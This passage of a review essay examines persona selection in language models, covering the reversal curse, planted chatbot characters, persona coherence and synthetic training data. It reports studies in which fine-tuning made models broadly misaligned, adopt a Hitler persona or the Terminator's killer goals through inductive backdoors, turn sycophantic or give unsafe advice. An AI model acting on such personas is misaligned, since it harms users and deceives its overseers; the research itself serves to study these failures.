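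Other remedies change the training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reverse questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data of a model with 1 billion parameters, which raised its success rate on such questions from near zero to 50%.

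A model that answers in both directions may still not have stored the fact as a single unit. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models trained to fill in hidden words, a method that helps with reverse questions. They found that a model could name an entity in reverse only if training had explicitly made it predict that entity. Measurements inside the models suggested that the two directions were stored separately, with little sign of a shared representation. Premise 2 requires the model to store a character as a unit. If models store characters the way they store these facts, a corpus could teach both directions without meeting that requirement.

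Calderon and colleagues are more optimistic about web facts. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and they conclude that the models have the association in both directions but can't always recall it. But a model may not need a two-way association to do well on these tests. When the candidate names are in the prompt, it can check each one in the direction it learned, much as Gemini did with the celebrities.

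### From a behaviour to a character

On the persona account, a model fine-tuned on insecure code goes from a behaviour to a character. A corpus that contains the fact only in the form "Pangolin answers in German" trains the model to go from the character to the behaviour. Tests that give Pangolin's name and check for German use that same direction, so even a perfect score would not show that the model could go from German to Pangolin.

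However, inferring a character from its behaviour is not strictly a reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that exchanging the two ends of a statement doesn't always produce a valid inverse. Pangolin answers in German, but so do many people. A German answer is therefore only evidence that the speaker is Pangolin, and the strength of that evidence depends on who else might be speaking.

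The evidence term in the earlier formula for persona selection is how likely a persona is to give the response, which depends on knowledge in the forward direction, from character to behaviour. If a model already gives Pangolin some probability, training on German answers could in principle increase Pangolin's contribution to its predictions without the model having to recall the name from the behaviour. This fits the film-review experiment, in which rewards for German worked only on models that had read about Pangolin. The reversal curse therefore hinders recalling a character from a behaviour more than it hinders selecting one through training.

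Stories are also less prone to the reversal curse than descriptions. A scene shows a character's manner and habits together, and the manner often comes first. In the *Story Imprinting* test with sarcasm and numbered lists, the sarcasm probably came before the animals in the stories, as it did in the test. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can link traits in an order that its corpus lacks.

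### Naming a chatbot from its behaviour

Imran and colleagues directly tested whether a model can infer a character from its behaviour. They invented three chatbots: Pangolin; Albatross, which answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They wrote five question-and-answer pairs about each chatbot by hand, expanded the set to about 300 pairs by data augmentation, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on them.

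In the first experiment, the prompt contained a conversation in which the Assistant had already behaved like one of the chatbots. The researchers then asked the model what its name was and how it behaved, using 100 different conversations for each number of examples. When the conversation included one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin in at least 84% of its answers and Axolotl in less than 1%. To do this, it had to connect the German text in the prompt with a description it had seen only in training.

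GPT-4o reliably named Pangolin but not Albatross, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's behaviour than before. GPT-4o mini did not reliably name any of the three. GPT-4o named Pangolin 49% of the time even when the prompt contained no examples, so the German replies strengthened a preference that the descriptions had already produced.

The models described the behaviour correctly more often than they named the chatbot. Describing it was easier because the prompt contained examples of the behaviour, while the name was available only from the training data. Imran and colleagues note that Pangolin's name takes fewer tokens than the other two in most contexts, which might make it easier to produce. But the length of the name can't explain why the models also described Pangolin's behaviour more successfully than the others'.

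The training pairs suggest that the reversal curse did not cause the failures. In some pairs, the question was which chatbot to talk to for replies in German, or for replies full of words that begin with vowels, and the answer was the chatbot's name. The models had therefore been trained to go from a description of a behaviour to a name, but not from an example of the behaviour to its description. GPT-4o could apparently recognise German text as a case of "replies in German", but it did not reliably connect a run of words beginning with vowels to Axolotl.

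#### Training towards Axolotl

In the second experiment, the researchers put the examples into training instead of the prompt. They generated answers with a language model told to use words beginning with vowels, and sorted the answers by how well they followed this rule. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on these answers in seven rounds of 50. In the first round, 30 to 40% of the words in each answer began with a vowel, and in the last round more than 90% did. The answers never mentioned Axolotl or its rule. A control copy of GPT-4o that had not been trained on the chatbot descriptions went through the same rounds.

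After four rounds, half of the words in the treated model's answers began with a vowel. The control took all seven rounds to reach that level. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference between the two versions. This experiment resembles persona selection more closely than the first, because the model learned the behaviour from ordinary training examples and the earlier descriptions changed how quickly it did so.

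The researchers also asked the treated model for its name after each round, to find out whether it had identified itself with Axolotl. It answered "Axolotl" more often up to the second round, but then the rate mostly fell, and from the sixth round it was below its starting level. Words beginning with vowels rose sharply in the fourth round, when the model was already calling itself Axolotl less often. Imran and colleagues suggest that further training may have made the model forget the earlier descriptions.

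The results also have a simpler possible explanation, which is that reading many statements about words that begin with vowels may have made that rule easier to learn, whether or not the model attached it to a character. The control can't rule this out because it had seen no descriptions. A better control would have learned the same rule without any mention of a chatbot, for example as a fact about poetry. The descriptions also made the treated model's answers shorter and more alike in length, and the researchers don't know how that affected the scores. The experiment shows that descriptions can speed up later training, but not that the model selected Axolotl.

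### Why rewording matters

In the Pangolin experiments, a description also had almost no effect until the researchers reworded it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, offer an explanation based on models they trained from scratch. They invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies that gave six facts about each, such as date of birth, university and employer. After training a model on all the biographies, they fine-tuned it on questions about half the people and tested it on the other half.

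With one biography per person, the model reproduced the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, which differed in wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. When the biographies differed only in wording, it answered 41% correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's activations as it processed a biography, which showed where the model stored each fact. In the model trained on one biography per person, the classifiers could almost never read the employer until just before the text mentioned it. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding facts, such as the birthday and the university, instead of to the person. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six facts near the start of the text, before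 any of them had appeared.

The same could happen with a planted character. A model trained on one fixed description could learn the sequence of words without associating the traits with the character. It could then repeat the description but not use it, as happened with the chatbots in the Pangolin experiments.

More varied descriptions of one group of people can also teach a model how to store facts about another. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each of them still had only one biography. This suggests that a model pretrained on the web, where many people and characters appear in varied texts, might need little rewording to learn a new one. But GPT-3 had such pretraining and still learned nothing usable from unvaried chatbot descriptions. One reason may be that the varied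 texts only help if they are similar to the new descriptions. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with general text from Wikipedia and books, the added text did not help the model answer questions about the original people.

Rewording the training text does not remove the reversal curse. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in a companion paper with the same main title, gave the model facts about a person and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to zero even when the question listed all six facts and the training data contained five varied biographies per person. It improved only when the biographies put some of the facts before the person's name.

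#### The same facts in the prompt

A model that fails to answer reverse questions after fine-tuning may succeed when the same text is in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities both ways. The model scored near zero after fine-tuning and nearly perfectly with the whole dataset in the prompt. So it could make the inference, but fine-tuning had not stored the facts in a form that allowed it.

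The researchers then used this ability to improve the training data by having a model write rewordings, reversals and other inferences from the training texts and adding them to the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked about as well as putting the original texts in the prompt. But the new texts included reversed statements, so the model no longer had to reverse anything by itself. When Chaudhry and colleagues tried a similar method on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the benefit disappeared on a second set of facts learned without such additions, so the model had learned the extra statements and not a general ability to reverse facts.

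Isolated facts may also be an unusually hard case. Lampinen and colleagues built a system of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with nonsense ones, and described the system in 2,200 short documents. A model fine-tuned on these documents alone answered reverse questions better than chance. The researchers suggest that a model may be able to infer the answers from related facts. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings may work out that eagles are birds without reversing the first statement.

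A detailed character is more like this system than like a list of celebrities. The map collector in the earlier example has several traits that can appear together in many combinations, so a model has more than one way to get from one trait to another. Tests with characters as simple as Pangolin may therefore underestimate what a model can do with richer characters, planted or pretrained. But even in this system, when the documents gave only one fact about a category, the model did poorly on everything else that followed from it, and having the documents in the prompt barely helped.

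### What the failures mean for premise 1

Web text describes well-known characters in many wordings and in both directions. An essay might name Hamlet and then describe his indecision, while a quiz might quote a line and ask who speaks it. For the Wikipedia facts, Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of question wording. Reversing the question lowered GPT-5's accuracy by only 9 points, whereas accuracy on invented celebrities fell to about zero. Failures with planted characters may therefore understate what models can do with pretrained personas.

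This advantage is likely to be smaller for obscure characters. Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly as many facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages as from the most-read ones. But without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-read. A persona that appears in few texts, or always in the same kind of text, may be about as hard to elicit as a badly planted one. None of these experiments directly compares a planted character with a pretrained persona, and knowing a fact about a character is not the same as behaving like that character.

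Rewording the corpus raises the opposite worry, that successes with planted characters overstate what a model does by itself. Three hundred versions of a chatbot's description give it a prominence that few characters have on the web. Some rewordings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", also state the fact in reverse, so a model that names Pangolin after a request for German was trained on the answer. A convincing test of premise 1 would leave out every text that leads from the cue to the trait in question, but include such texts for other characters so that the model could learn the general pattern. Counting paraphrases is not enough, because machine-written ones tend to be similar in style.

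How much a failure counts against premise 1 depends on the corpus. If the corpus described each character in only one wording, as with the 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, the failure shows mainly that the corpus was poor. The model may never have associated the traits with the character, and premise 1 applies only to characters that a model has learned about.

The celebrity results are harder to dismiss, because those facts came in 30 wordings and the model could use them in the trained direction. The results count against a broad version of premise 1, in which any trait brings up the rest of the character however the model learned about it. They don't rule out a narrower version, in which a trait works as a cue if the training texts lead from it to the character or to the character's other traits. The narrower version is enough for persona selection if pretraining text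 contains these links, for example from careless or malicious code to other signs of a malicious author. Experiments on planted characters can't show whether web text contains such links.

The strongest evidence against premise 1 is that GPT-4o did not reliably name Axolotl or Albatross from examples of their behaviour, even though their descriptions varied in wording and some put the behaviour before the name. Similarly, GPT-3 failed to answer in German when given Pangolin's name, although the descriptions were varied and the test followed their order. However, each of these chatbots had only one habit, and the tests required the model to connect that habit with a name. Premise 1 is about moving from one trait to another, and the best evidence on that is still the test with sarcasm and numbered lists, in which the model succeeded.

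## One consistent character compared with many contradictory ones

The sarcastic character in that test was easy to learn in one respect, because the researchers wrote the stories so that its mannerisms and its animal always went together. Web text seldom describes a type of person so consistently. If one trait brings up the others only when the training text is that consistent, planted characters are a poor guide to many pretrained personas. Premise 3, that models store and select both kinds in the same way, would then be doubtful.

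### What makes a character coherent

A character is coherent in a corpus if the texts agree about it closely enough that some of its traits predict the others. Its behavior can still vary with the situation, as long as it varies consistently. The advisers in the sabotage stories are coherent because they are reliably kind to polite people and harmful to rude ones.

Most planted characters have a fixed list of traits, and nothing in the corpus conflicts with it. A named figure can be almost as consistent without an experimenter arranging it. Writers largely agree on where Adolf Hitler was born, what music he liked and what he did, though they disagree about what drove him. An archetype such as the rogue AI has no agreed list of traits. In some stories it hates people, in others it wants to protect them from themselves, and in others it barely notices them. Knowing that a story features a rogue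 AI isn't enough to predict whether it will lie, plead or bargain.

### Personas as clusters of speakers

Many speakers can also share a persona. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, used this idea to explain how a model could tell truth from falsehood when its pretraining text contains both and labels neither. They describe the text as the product of two random steps:

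θ ~ p(θ | λ)

x ~ p(x | θ)

Here an agent is a source of text, such as the BBC, θ stands for its beliefs and style, and x is a text it wrote. Each agent comes from a persona λ, which in this account is a cluster of similar agents, so a persona is closer to an archetype than to a single speaker's character.

A model that has learned the cluster could recognise a truthful source from a few signs, such as a formal style, and then continue the text truthfully, even on a subject that the source had never discussed. Joshi and colleagues predicted that this would work only if truthful agents resemble one another.

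#### The arithmetic experiment

To test the prediction, the researchers invented arithmetic operators and gave each one a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 gives 5 if it means addition and 1 if it means subtraction. Simulated agents wrote equations with these operators, and each equation began with its agent's label. Truthful agents used an operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time. The researchers then used the equations to train small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch.

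The main test had seven agents and four operators. In the training data, three agents used all four operators and the other four used only three. In one version of the data, two of the first three agents were truthful about every operator and the third was truthful about none. In the other version, each of these three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between agents. The researchers then checked how the model answered for each of the other four agents on the operator that agent had not used in training.

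When the data contained a truthful cluster, the model favoured true answers for the agent that had been truthful about the other three operators and false answers for the agent that had been untruthful about them. Without the cluster, there was no clear pattern. The model even favoured false answers for the most truthful of the partly described agents, apparently because the most similar fully described agent was untruthful about the missing operator.

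This is direct evidence that coherence matters, because the researchers varied the structure of the data and kept the task the same. It also suggests that the model fills in a partial character's missing traits from similar characters. Few characters resemble one with a compulsion to mention bees, so its corpus has to supply the traits.

To study how the model arrived at its answers, the researchers also trained simple classifiers on its activations just before it answered a question about the missing operator. The classifiers identified the true answer with 92 to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79 to 96%, whichever agent the question concerned. For unrelated answers, the corresponding figures were at most 48% and 25%. The model therefore seems to compute both answers and select the one that suits the agent.

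However, this experiment used a four-layer network and clean data. Every equation named its agent, whereas a model trained on web text has to infer who is speaking. The truthful agents also agreed on nearly everything, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that real truthful sources do not.

#### Truthfulness in a chat model

For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Alpaca, a chat-tuned model, on true answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Training on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets of the same size brought no improvement, so practice in answering questions can't explain the gain.

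The results suggest that fine-tuning moved Alpaca towards a truthful or an untruthful persona that it already had. But a model can also raise its TruthfulQA score by learning to answer "no", because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a second set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness carries over to other questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

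Joshi and colleagues also used Alpaca's activations on the question alone to predict, somewhat better than chance, whether it would answer truthfully. The predictions worked better for questions about economics than for questions about stereotypes. They suggest there may be many smaller clusters of truthful speakers instead of one that covers every topic.

### What one piece of evidence reveals

The effect of coherence also shows up in the formula for persona selection. Suppose an experimenter has planted three chatbots, each equally probable at the start, and only one of them speaks German. That one answers in German with a probability of 0.99, and the other two with a probability of 0.01. After a single German answer, the probability that the German speaker wrote it is

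0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98

Now suppose the evidence is a piece of insecure code, and its author could be a novice, a careless professional or a malicious coder. The table uses invented numbers for both cases.

| Candidate | Probability before | Probability of producing the evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-speaking chatbot | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Each of the other two chatbots | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
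| Novice | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Careless professional | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Malicious coder | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The malicious coder is by far the most likely of the three to write such code, but ends up with a probability of only about 0.17 because malicious coders are rare to begin with.

As in the earlier calculation with a malicious author, further examples would raise that figure, but how far depends on which candidates are considered. Suppose one coder in ten is a novice who knows nothing about security and is as likely as the malicious coder to leave a vulnerability. Such novices would be twice as common as malicious coders, and further examples would never change that ratio, so the probability of malice could not rise above one third.

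After identifying the author, the model also has to infer the author's other traits. If the experimenter's documents describe the German-speaking chatbot as rude, then it is rude. Malicious coders vary more. Some want money, some want revenge, and perhaps one in five would wish harm on strangers. Given one piece of insecure code, the probability that its author has such a wish would then be only 0.17 × 0.2, or about 3%.

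Experimenters who plant characters choose each character's traits and can influence its starting probability by changing the number of documents about it. They don't fully control that probability, as GPT-4o's initial bias toward the name Pangolin showed, but they can at least measure such a bias. For the malicious coder, nobody knows the starting probability, all the competing characters, or which other traits the model learned to associate with it in pretraining.

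The planted example also looks decisive partly because it leaves out everyone else who speaks German. Suppose each chatbot starts with a probability of 0.01, and the remaining 0.97 belongs to other speakers, who answer in German 2% of the time. A German answer then raises the probability of the German-speaking chatbot to about 0.34 instead of 0.98.

### Named figures and whole centuries

Some personas fall between these two cases. The model learned them from the web, but an experimenter can predict much of what they contain. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola et al., 2025) studied several, mostly by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on small, narrow datasets.

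One dataset consisted of 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and did not identify him by itself. After fine-tuning on this dataset, the model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

A person who read all 90 facts together could probably have foreseen this. Many people like Wagner, but the number who fit every fact shrinks quickly as the list grows. If each fact independently fitted one person in ten, ten facts would fit one person in ten billion. Once the facts single out Hitler, the rest of the character comes from what people have written about him on the web.

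The effect of the old bird names mentioned earlier was harder to foresee. After fine-tuning on only 208 examples of them, the model described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Someone might have guessed that old names would lead to old-fashioned language, but it is less obvious that they would affect answers about technology or the number of US states.

Betley and colleagues say that this nineteenth-century persona need not be one coherent character and could be a collection of characters and behaviours with only the period in common. If so, one can predict traits that nearly everyone of the time shared, such as not knowing about aeroplanes. The bird names give much less reason to expect any particular view on matters that divided people then, such as free trade.

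Fine-tuning data full of archaic bird names fits a nineteenth-century speaker, but an assistant that sounds nineteenth-century only when asked about birds would fit equally well. Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining favors the first, because the pretraining data contains many speakers from that century and none who switch centuries when birds come up. They offer this as speculation after the fact, and say they have no general theory for predicting what training on a narrow dataset will do.

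In another experiment, the model was trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Its features related to Israel in general became more active, but its features for Israeli food did not. It's hard to say which character the model would have selected here, and a broad association with Israel explains the result about as well as a character would.

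#### A named figure with two versions

Texts about the Terminator, the robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, conflict because he is a killer in the first film, set in 1984, and a protector in the sequels. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the protector's goals. When they told it that the year was 1984, it sometimes adopted the killer's goals, which were not in the fine-tuning data. The model had apparently learned both versions, and the year determined which one appeared. Contradictory texts therefore don't have to produce a mixed character if the context shows which version applies.

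A reader of the study on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the goals in the training data were specific enough for anyone who knew the films to recognise, so the result was less mysterious than it first seemed. Betley and colleagues agreed but said the opposite outcome would have been just as reasonable. A later film shows the protector already at work in 1984, and the training data said he had been protecting the heroine since 1973. So even when the character is obvious, it can be hard to predict which version of him the model will adopt.

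Generalisation can also depend on the random seed. In a further experiment, the model had to act as particular US presidents in response to coded prompts. Among training runs that differed only in their seeds, some generalised perfectly to presidents whose codes were not in the training data, while others stayed at chance level.

#### Forecasting how far a trait spreads

For some traits, measurements on other models make a forecast possible. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five chat-tuned models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine. They compared how often each model gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as cooking or home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

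For each pair of subjects, the results for all five models lay close to a single straight line after a standard statistical transformation of the rates. When the researchers used lines fitted to four models to predict the fifth, the predictions accounted for a median of 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% in unsafe advice.

These forecasts require someone to choose the trait and measure it beforehand. They can estimate how much unsafe advice about home repairs will follow from training on unsafe medical advice, but unless someone has thought to test for it, they can't predict that the model will also start talking about enslaving humanity.

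*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that sycophancy showed up more strongly than an "evil" character on subjects outside the training data. Coherence may partly explain the difference, since a flatterer behaves in much the same way on every subject, while there are many ways to be harmful. But developers also train chat models to avoid harm, which could weaken the evil character however coherent it is.

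### Whether planted coherence makes selection look too clean

Critics can argue that planted-character experiments make persona selection look more clear-cut than it is. The experimenter supplies a few candidates and a cue that separates them, and the corpus contains nothing that contradicts the trait under test. Success shows that a model can select a character when selection is easy. By contrast, a set of insecure programs could come from many kinds of author, with variation within each kind. A model trained on them might become a mixture of these authors, or learn something that doesn't correspond to any character.

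Harmful personas inside models seem to vary. When Vetter and colleagues artificially strengthened individual features in the chat-tuned model Gemma 2, different features produced different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt. One produced megalomaniac declarations, another strict rules about how men and women should behave, and a third rhetoric about mass mobilisation. The web documents that activated such features most strongly were stories of villains and domination, themes that fit many characters.

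Defenders can reply that many pretrained personas are coherent too. The Hitler experiment supports them, because harmless facts about him brought out the rest of his persona without any planted description. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, offer some evidence for a more general type of persona. At many points in the pretraining of the base model OLMo-3-7B, they looked for a persona direction for "evil", which is a pattern in the model's activations that tracks the trait. They also sorted the model's evil texts by motive: harm as a means to an end, wounded pride, idealism, or pleasure in cruelty.

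The mix of motives was fairly stable. Wounded pride and idealism were rare at every stage, though cruelty for pleasure became more common early in pretraining. The direction also worked across different kinds of text. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted it from narration and added it to the model's activations while it wrote dialogue, the average evil score rose by about 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100, from close to 1.

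This shows that the model represents evil as a general trait, but not that it has one coherent evil character. The prompts used to elicit the evil texts partly determined their mix of motives. The direction is also an average over many texts, so it could exist even if the villains in them had little in common besides being evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that they analyze only traits and leave whole characters to later work.

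Models may also make characters more consistent than people are. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes a system that trains models to express a given person's views. If the person supported military spending but was socially liberal, the model often expressed a single consistent outlook instead. The paper suggests this happened because one training stage penalised contradiction and because most people's views in the training data fitted one ideology. Only the second cause could apply to ordinary pretraining. If it does, pretrained personas may be stereotypes that are about as uniform as planted characters.

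Coherence also doesn't guarantee that a model will adopt a character. Minder and colleagues describe the usual Assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. To replace it with something more consistent, they added short first-person reflections by one designed persona to about 10% of the documents in a pretraining corpus. The reflections reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas when the later chat training used answers written in the same persona, but most of that benefit disappeared with ordinary chat answers.

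The reply therefore works better for named figures than for archetypes. Planted characters are a reasonable stand-in for someone like Hitler, whom many texts describe in the same way, but a weaker one for an archetype like the malicious coder. The persona explanation of emergent misalignment relies on such archetypes.

### Corpora that contradict themselves

An experiment could address the objection by planting the same character several times with different amounts of contradiction. In the first corpus, all the texts would agree. In the second, a quarter would conflict with the rest, and in the third, half would. The experimenter would then test whether one trait still elicits the others. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with a fine-tuned language model, though several come close.

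The arithmetic experiment varied how much agents agreed with each other, but it used tiny models trained from scratch. The rival characters in *Story Imprinting* react to the same trigger in opposite ways, but each is consistent, so a model can tell them apart by their manner. The Assistant still followed the more Assistant-like character, though less often, when the trigger came in the user's first message, before any helpful replies.

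Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied contradictory training data that involved no characters. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how each model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that his error generator could produce. A model with no preference would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

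When the errors were random, the correct solution received 59% in a model with 86 million parameters, a modest advantage that smaller models did not show on this corpus. When every error of a given type followed the same false rule, the correct solution received about 49%, and models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no preference either. The correct solution did have some advantage over one differently constructed false rule, so making errors consistent doesn't always eliminate that advantage.

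If characters behave like these rules, a consistent planted character could persist despite text that contradicts it, while details that vary from one story to the next would tend to fade. This is only an analogy, though, because nothing in the experiment corresponds to a speaker with several traits.

The closest test with planted characters is a separate experiment by Berglund and colleagues with 60 invented chatbots. In the training data, two fictitious news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained examples that matched one source or the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3 what the remaining 20 did. The model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all of the first 40, and 92% of the time when it had been right about three quarters of them.

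The model had therefore learned which source was more reliable and applied this to chatbots for which it had seen no examples. Contradictory descriptions did little harm as long as each carried a label and one source was usually right. Web text about rogue AIs rarely shows so clearly which descriptions are reliable. The test covered only what the model could recall about each chatbot. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make the model act on the more reliable description, their early results were inconclusive.

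## Training texts written by a language model

People wrote most of the text that models learn from in pretraining, but a language model, called the generator, writes nearly every planted corpus. A generator artifact is a pattern that the generator adds to the corpus without the experimenter intending it. If the fine-tuned model learns an artifact and the experimenter mistakes it for part of the character, the result is poor evidence about personas learned from human writing.

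### What a generator adds to a character

Generators tend to add traits that usually accompany the one requested. If an experimenter requests a character who studied at MIT, the generator may also make the character rich and set the story in Boston. A model that later imitates this character could be responding to the wealth or the city rather than to MIT. *Story Imprinting* gives this as the reason for filling in university names only after the generator had finished each story. Most traits can't be added afterwards. To write a sarcastic character, for example, the generator needs the trait in its instructions.

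The stories in a corpus may also resemble each other too closely. The 6,000 stories in each sabotage dataset came from 140 everyday scenarios, or about 43 stories per scenario. All the sabotage stories have the same plot, in which an insult turns good advice bad. A model could learn this plot without learning much about the person in it.

In that case the researchers chose the plot. How often generators repeat plots unprompted is less clear, because the available measurements mostly concern wording. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compares two human-written datasets with two sets of instructions that a model invented on behalf of many personas, a common way to make synthetic data more varied. One measure was how much the text shrinks when compressed, since repetitive text shrinks more.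 The human datasets shrank by factors of 2.47 and 2.58, and the synthetic ones by 2.84 and 3.20. The synthetic instructions were also less diverse on the other four measures.

In longer creative texts, however, the large model DeepSeek-V3 used more varied wording than humans did on most measures when Kambhatla and colleagues assigned it personas and limited the length of its answers. Adding detail to the personas made little difference. Answers written for a detailed persona and for a one-phrase version of it had an average similarity of 0.79, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Longer instructions made the answers more alike, perhaps because the instructions overrode the persona. Prompts for planted-character stories are often long and specific, so a corpus with thousands of differently named characters may contain much less variety than it appears to.

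The model that writes the training texts is usually chat-tuned, so its helpful characters may also sound like a chatbot. The affinity effect is the finding that the Assistant takes up habits from characters who resemble it, but these characters may resemble it in their values or only in how they phrase advice. An effect that depends on shared values would support persona selection more strongly than one that depends on phrasing.

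### From web documents to emergent misalignment

Researchers can use emergent misalignment to compare human-written and machine-written text, because the personas involved supposedly come from the web. Vetter and colleagues looked for the web documents behind these personas, then tested whether training on them would make a model misaligned.

The researchers first fine-tuned four chat-tuned models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned. To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. For each model, they selected 25 to 39 features that had become stronger and looked relevant, such as features for sarcasm or manipulation.

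About a fifth of these features caused misalignment when artificially strengthened in well-behaved models. The most powerful one, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to turn a chatbot "evil". Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Among the features that had changed most, randomly chosen ones almost never caused misalignment.

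#### The documents behind the features

The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a public collection of web text as a substitute. They sampled one million documents, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features that cause misalignment, they ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated the feature.

The high-ranking texts about villains and domination included fan pages about fictional characters, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports of vigilantes who presented harm as self-defence. Other features responded more to style than to subject. Features for sarcasm were active on mocking texts about many subjects, and for some features no topic made up more than 10% of the top 1,000 documents. This range looks more like an archetype than a single character.

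The ranking shows which documents activate a feature, but not whether a model learned the feature from them. As a partial check, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for each of its features. In 21 of 23 cases, the feature became more active.

#### Human documents and synthetic pairs

For the main test, the researchers chose one feature in each of three models. They filtered the top 50,000 documents for quality and misaligned content, had a language model write a user question to go with each document, and kept the 1,000 best pairs. In one version of the training data, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but preserved the content and tone of the human text. In a synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer on the same theme as each document.

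The table shows the results for two models trained on 1,000 pairs at the higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is also coherent.

| Training text | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatted human documents, chosen by feature | 4.58% | 32.08% | 2.29% | 73.33% |
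| Synthetic pairs seeded from such documents | 10.42% | 9.58% | 6.25% | 16.25% |
| Random human documents | 1.67% | 37.08% | 3.75% | 66.25% |
| Synthetic pairs seeded from random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% | 3.75% | 9.17% |

Gemma 3's 4.58% was the highest rate any model reached on reformatted human documents. Gentler training kept the models more coherent but produced even less misalignment. Synthetic pairs also caused misalignment across models. After training on pairs derived from Gemma 3's feature, Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.83% of the time and incoherent ones only 5% of the time.

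The human documents damaged the models so much that these rates are hard to interpret, because a model that mostly writes nonsense has few chances to give a coherent harmful answer. Among coherent answers, the misaligned share for Gemma 3 is about 6.7% after human documents and 11.5% after synthetic pairs, a smaller gap than in the table. For Gemma 2, the share is higher after human documents (8.6%) than after synthetic pairs (7.5%). Random human documents gave Gemma 2 its highest share, about 11%, although nobody had chosen them for containing villains. Some of these answers probably come from damage to the model rather than from a persona.

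The comparison between the two kinds of synthetic pairs avoids most of this problem. Vetter and colleagues measured the difference as an odds ratio. For Gemma 3 at the higher learning rate, 25 of 240 answers were misaligned after pairs from the selected documents, and 19 of 480 after pairs from random ones:

(25 / 215) / (19 / 461) ≈ 2.82

Combining both models and two learning rates gave an odds ratio of 2.32 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51), so the content of the documents seems to matter. But only the Gemma 3 comparison above was statistically significant by itself. Vetter and colleagues also warn against reading the p-value as a general result, because the answers came from repeated sampling on eight questions, with one training run per condition. They screened the selected documents for misaligned content but describe no such step for the random ones, so some of the difference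 may come from that screening and not from the persona feature.

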